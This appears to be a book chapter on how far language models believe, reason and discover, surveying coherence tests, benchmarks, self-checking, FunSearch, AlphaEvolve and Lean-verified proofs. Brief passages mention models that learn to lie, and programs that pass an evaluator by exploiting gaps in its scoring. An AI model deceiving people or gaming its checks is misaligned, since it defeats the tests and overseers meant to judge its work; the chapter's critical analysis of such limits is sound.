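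In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists ask when a contradiction counts as a fault. They point out that people's beliefs should be consistent because the world those beliefs are about is consistent. Text is full of contradictions, so a model that has only learned to predict text may be predicting well when it contradicts itself. Hofweber and his coauthors agree with skybrian on this point. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they think that training for truthfulness can give a model's internal states the function of being true, and two contradictory states can't both be true.

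They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. A tester asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways to say yes, and all the ways to say no. The strength of belief, or credence, is

$$cr(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether polar bears live in the Arctic, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to yes, 0.2 to no and 0.2 to evasive replies. Without the evasive replies, its credence that they live there is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so its credence that they don't should be 0.25. If the tester asks about that separately and gets 0.5, the model is incoherent.

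An argument by the philosopher James Joyce shows why this is a defect in anything that aims at truth. Score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so that lower totals are better. Then compare the incoherent pair with a coherent pair nearby:

| Credence in *p*, and in not-*p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
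| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 | 0.75² + 0.5² = 0.8125 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.375² + 0.375² = 0.28125 | 0.625² + 0.625² = 0.78125 |

The second pair does better however the facts turn out. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set does better in every possible case, and that no set does better than a coherent one in every possible case.

The formula measures only a model's answers, so it would fail on a model that had learned to lie. Contradictions in a real model's answers are also hard to interpret, because developers train the model first on inconsistent text and then for truthfulness, and either stage could be the cause. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers can separate the effects of the two stages only by training models on text whose consistency they control. They report that in early experiments of this kind, a model's probabilities followed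 the amount of contradiction in its training text.

People would not pass a strict coherence test either. In a well-known study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman described as a former student activist was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. So an incoherent model could still have beliefs. Coherent answers can also be false, as the story of the planet Vulcan was. Training can therefore spoil the test, because a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can learn to repeat its mistakes.

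### Easy questions, new games and unknown facts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail at easy questions, whereas most benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a hard problem at all. Its 544 questions are simple for people and are grouped into families of four close variants. In one, the model sees a photograph of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

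The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Randomly scattered mistakes would explain much of this fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). If the mistakes had all come from a few families of questions that the model always got wrong, the score would have stayed near 97%. The fall therefore suggests that the best models have few fixed gaps but occasionally slip on nearly any kind of question, which matters just as much to someone who relies on a model every day.

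Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, likewise attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. These failures are weak evidence of what a model can learn from text, because a model that miscounts the mugs may still know what steam is, as a person with poor eyesight does.

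Like Marcus and Davis, Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models would get wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general. They published about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Developers can still train on similar questions about mugs and signs, and the test can't distinguish a model that has become more careful in general from one that has been trained to count mugs.

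ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games they have never seen, without instructions, and is meant to make memory useless. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

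The scores from March showed only what those models did with that setup. Anyone who concluded from them that language models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar world had to withdraw the claim within eight months. Astra's two scores differed by nearly 30 points although the model was the same both times, which is a good example of performance falling short of competence. A high score on these games is better evidence of learning than a high score on an exam, because no text contains the answers, but it is evidence only about small games with clear goals. Developers can also build thousands of practice games, and a model that has played them may have learned how such games usually work, as an experienced video game player has.

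A last kind of test is about what models do when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

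*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different levels of effort, so small differences would mean little, but these are large.

A guessing rate of 59% means that a model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. It doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its guessing rate is 60%. Another gets 30 right, gets 14 wrong and declines 56, for a rate of 20%. The second model guesses far less often when it doesn't know, but it gives more false answers and many fewer true ones.

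A low rate is evidence that something in the model distinguishes the facts it has from the facts it lacks, but only if the model also answers plenty of questions correctly. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Developers could lower the rate by training a model to decline more often, without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know. Students also guess deliberately when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers. Announcing a penalty in advance, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would make the test more informative, because a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should decline more often as the penalty rises.

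## What happens when a language model's output is checked

A checker that throws out a model's bad answers before anyone relies on them can improve its output, whereas a test only measures how good the answers are. If scientific understanding consists of stories that have survived scrutiny, adding such a checker should make a large difference, and it should matter who or what does the checking.

### Models that check themselves

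The easiest way to check a model's answer is to have the same model review it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and then answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
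| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

No model improved on either test, though GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test, so a drop of two or three points could be chance. Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7 points in mathematics and 15 in common sense, but Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising. With the same help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on common sense. Those questions have five options each, so a program that replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option would have raised the score to about 87.9% in two rounds, which means the answer key could explain nearly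 all of the gain.

A little algebra shows why reviewing is risky for a model that is already good. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the chance that a review spoils a right answer, and *c* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The new share of right answers is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,c$$

which is an improvement only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ab*. GPT-4 got 95.5% of the mathematics problems right at first, so it would have had to repair wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to repair a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

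Having copies of a model criticise one another's answers to mathematics problems worked less well than taking the most common answer. With nine answers to each problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting reached 88.2%.

Developers have since trained models by rewarding solutions whose final answer a program finds correct. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as the main way to train the leading reasoning models, and notes that it works only where something outside the model can establish the right answer.

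This training rewards a model for producing good solutions, not for recognising bad ones. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to generate solutions became little better at judging them, and some became worse. Models trained to judge their own solutions became much better at it. They could also judge other models' solutions and needed fewer tokens to solve a problem. So the failure of 2023 came from how developers had trained those models, and further training can reduce it. The training in self-checking still relied on answers that something else had already checked.

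### Whether judging is easier than producing

People can often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and language models show a similar gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact. The models learned to tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. At some stages they judged well above chance but produced almost no right answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

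Comparing the two abilities takes some care, because guessing "yes" or "no" succeeds half the time and guessing the name of an invented cure almost never does. If only one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a model that approves everything scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what the better of two mindless strategies, always approving or always rejecting, would score:

$$U'_V = U_V - \max(\alpha,\ 1-\alpha)$$

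Here *U*ᵥ is the share of correct judgements and α the share of proposed answers that are wrong.

When the experimenters changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. This is a serious fault in a checker. The new training text had never ruled out the old answer, and ordinary writing often doesn't either, so a model may approve a story that scientists have replaced along with the story that replaced it.

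The advantage of judging is much less clear for mathematical proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write university-level proofs and judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had marked. The last column below applies the formula for the chance that a story is true given that it passed a check, assuming half the proofs are valid.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Chance that an accepted proof is valid |
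|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% |

These were hard cases, because Kong and colleagues had kept proofs on which another model gave conflicting verdicts. The leading models of late 2026 are also newer than the ones tested. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter but wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always over harmless omissions or notation. Its score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the model also gave sound reasons for it. On a set of problems used to test both writing and checking proofs, the models that wrote better proofs tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones but worse at accepting valid ones.

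Repeating a check with the same model helps less than adding independent checks would. Kong and colleagues trained a model to judge proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs approved it. A single run passed 23% of flawed proofs. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have passed fewer than one in 100,000 (0.23⁸ ≈ 0.000008), but they passed 15%. The test had only 94 proofs, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Because the eight runs came from one model, they mostly missed the same errors.

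Being good at producing answers doesn't guarantee being good at judging them, or the reverse. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) found that models specialised in proving theorems were worse at judging proofs than general-purpose models, probably because they had practised writing correct proofs but never spotting errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained models that learned to recognise round trips visiting every point of a network exactly once, but couldn't find such trips themselves. Although Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that judges badly must also write falsehoods, judging well doesn't ensure that a model can produce good answers.

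### FunSearch, step by step

For some problems, a short program can check the model's output without sharing the model's blind spots. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind for such problems. One of them is to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line. Three points count as a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would create a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

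In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and trying every combination is out of the question. FunSearch works on the problem like this:

1. *Set-up.* A person writes a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities is left open, and at first it gives every point the same priority.
2. *Proposal.* The system picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. A language model then writes a third version.
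3. *Scoring.* An evaluator runs the new version and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards versions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. *Selection.* The surviving versions go into a database divided into separate groups, called islands. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them with the best version from one of the others.
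5. *Repetition.* Steps 2 to 4 run about a million times.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A computer can easily check it by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points and confirming that the only point that would complete a line with them is not in the set. Finding the set was hard, and only four of 140 runs succeeded.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that the language model made little use of information about the problem, and that it was best seen as a source of varied, grammatically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Other models trained on enough code worked about as well. Even so, the model's guesses were far better than random changes to a program would have been, because it had learned how people write code.

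### Taking the parts away

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines and needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method uses 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49, and nobody had improved on that for 4 × 4 tables of ordinary or complex numbers in 56 years. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

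Novikov and colleagues also ran the system with parts missing:

| Part removed | What the system did instead |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time |
| Context | Left information about the problem out of the prompt |
| Stronger models | Used a single small model |
| Whole-program changes | Let the model change only one function |
| Prompts improved by the model | Used only prompts written by people |

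Every reduced version did worse at finding ways to multiply tables of numbers. The first two reductions also did worse on a problem about packing spheres. So the proposals, the memory of earlier attempts and the quality of the model all contributed. The importance of the stronger model contrasts with FunSearch, and suggests that a better model became more useful as the programs grew longer.

They did not remove the evaluator, and without it the system would have no way to choose between programs. *Position* (2026) describes a system that can run without its check. The system improves a language-model agent by examining the agent's failures, planning a change and testing the change before keeping it. In an experiment, removing the test hurt performance more than removing any other part, because faulty changes accumulated. Even without the test, the revised agent did better than one that had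 never been changed.

Such results call for caution because people build a good deal of knowledge into the set-up. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods often did about as well as elaborate ones, and warned that an apparent gain may come from what the researchers knew about the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. A program can also pass the check without solving the problem by exploiting a gap in the scoring, so a person has to catch such cases.

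### Proofs that a computer checks

FunSearch needs a score that rises gradually as the candidates improve. A proof usually has no such score, since one bad step may make it worthless. But a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable language. Lean is the most widely used of these languages, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as a way to spare mathematicians from repeatedly checking proofs by hand. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps already accepted.

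On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \text{ is non-trivial} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

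This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

The proof ran to 17 million lines, and nobody could have read it in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release, on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
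- The code compiled without errors for dozens of people, who all got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on. These checks were unlikely to share a mistake, unlike eight verdicts from one language model.

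Programs can't do all of the checking. A valid proof of the wrong statement would pass every mechanical check, so people had to make sure that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They had done so in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib.

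Alpöge and Claude share the credit for the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a journalist's account of months of repeated work in which an expert guided the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who recalled guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

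The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. The argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people. A much shorter Lean version, of 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second draft, at 265 pages, still rests on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true on better grounds than they have for most theorems, but hardly anyone understands the proof. That is awkward for the view that understanding consists of stories that survive scrutiny, because the proof has survived about as strict a check as exists. Defenders of the view could answer that it is about *explanatory* stories, and that 17 million lines of code don't yet explain anything to anyone.

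Checking by readers is still useful. According to Torres, on the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft.

A month earlier, AI had settled a central question about how hard some problems are. In the problem known as 3-SAT, a computer has to find out whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that no method could do fundamentally better, in the sense that

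$$\text{steps needed} \ \ge\ 2^{\delta n} \quad \text{for some fixed } \delta > 0$$

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and stated in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. In both refutations, the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If it grew like the square root of *n*, for example, 10,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to run in practice. So as far as anyone knows, answers to 3-SAT are still far easier to check than to find.

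People could follow this result much sooner. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. A Lean certificate gives the same assurance in both cases, but only the second case quickly led to proofs that people could explain to one another.

### Discovering laws that nobody has written down

A claim about nature has to be checked by measurement. A proof checker could not have settled whether Vulcan existed, for example. But a model that has read every physics textbook can often predict the measurement from memory, so NewtonBench, a test by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, uses altered laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the test as having 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with a hidden law that the designers made by modifying a real one. The model chooses the experiments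 and has to recover the law from the results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that gravity between two bodies falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Doubling the distance then cuts the force to an eighth, whereas Newton's law implies a quarter. A model that recites Newton's law will be wrong, and a single well-chosen experiment can show this. The harder tasks hide the altered law in a larger system of equations, so the model must work out which part of the behaviour comes from which law. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also limits the number of experiments, so the model can't measure everything.

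Researchers score the answers in two ways. One is whether the proposed formula is equivalent to the true one, leaving aside the values of constants. The other is how well it predicts new cases. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) measures this on 5,000 new inputs with

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log(\hat y_i + 1) - \log(y_i + 1)\right]^2}$$

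where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the predicted one. Predictions that are all 10% too high score about 0.095 when the values are large. The two scores can come apart, because a table of measurements like LOOK-UP, or a formula like Kepler's ellipses, could predict well and still fail the test of equivalence.

Another recent test, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), uses simulated rooms containing objects such as coloured balls. One room follows ordinary physics, and each of 14 others changes a single law. The model has to choose what to measure, which is closer to what a real scientist does. In NewtonBench, by contrast, the model is given the relevant variables at the start, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* ran its trials without measurement error, two advantages that Le Verrier lacked.

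These tests answer one sceptical argument, because a model that recovers a law that appears in no textbook can't have learned it from people who had already checked it. The model may still have learned from text what laws usually look like and how to design an experiment, as a physics student does. The experiments are also programs that return numbers as text, so success shows that a model can use the evidence it gets, but not whether its words are grounded in Harnad's sense.

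### A new enzyme and who found it

Claims about the natural world take longer to check. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), nobody yet knew what the system did. Researchers can use the databases to confirm that the genes exist and look like those of known enzymes, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work.

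The dispute was about where the idea came from. Other people may already have made a finding in biology, so the model may have remembered it. That doubt can't arise with an altered law of physics.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, raised the dispute. He told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

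The dispute doesn't affect whether the enzymes exist. If the two searches were independent, their agreement is some evidence that the finding is sound. But the origin of the finding matters a great deal to anyone who cites the case as evidence of what a model can discover. A full record of the prompts and each agent's steps would help settle how much people steered the search.

### General relativity from the text of 1911

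Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that would rule out memory in another way. He suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

The test is attractive because text from 1911 or earlier already describes Mercury's unexplained motion, so the model could check a new theory against a known measurement. The bending of starlight, which nobody had measured by 1911, could then serve as a second check.

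Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. A book from 1900 may survive in an edition with a preface from 1960, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a scan. If people today write the examples that teach the model to hold a conversation, they could also introduce modern ideas. Researchers could look for leaks by asking the model about later events, but a model that can't answer questions about the First World War might still have been trained on a page about curved space. A question can also give away much of the answer, for example by asking for a theory of gravity based on geometry.

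A success would also be easy to overstate, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the model could build on it. If the model failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

Open problems avoid most of these difficulties. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that a result that beats the best one known can't have been copied directly from the training text. The Lean proofs of 2026 are evidence of this kind, though only about mathematics.

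### The model or the whole system

When such a process succeeds, people disagree about what deserves the credit. In FunSearch, the model proposed programs, the evaluator rejected most of them, and people did some of the thinking between runs. One program that FunSearch wrote for a related problem raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed a symmetry in that program and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came after people read the model's code and understood something that the model had not pointed out.

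AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves the design of the evaluator to the customer, who therefore decides what counts as a good answer. The model then searches for one. Le Verrier and Galle divided their work in a similar way, but Le Verrier also chose the problem and could explain why the new planet mattered.

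How much people contribute varies widely. An expert guided the Riemann proof for months, while most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 each came from a single prompt, according to the journalist Torres cites. Mathematicians don't usually share credit for a theorem with its referees, so it would be odd to credit the whole system with an idea that a model produced from one prompt just because Lean checked it afterwards.

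However, deserving credit for an idea is different from having grounds to believe it. Before the check, the model's proof was one candidate among many and might have contained a mistake. The check gave everyone who learned of it, including any model given the result, a good reason to accept the theorem. That reliability belongs to the model and the checker together. Whether the model also understood what it wrote depends on what else it can do with the idea, such as explain it, simplify it or apply it to a problem that nobody has set.
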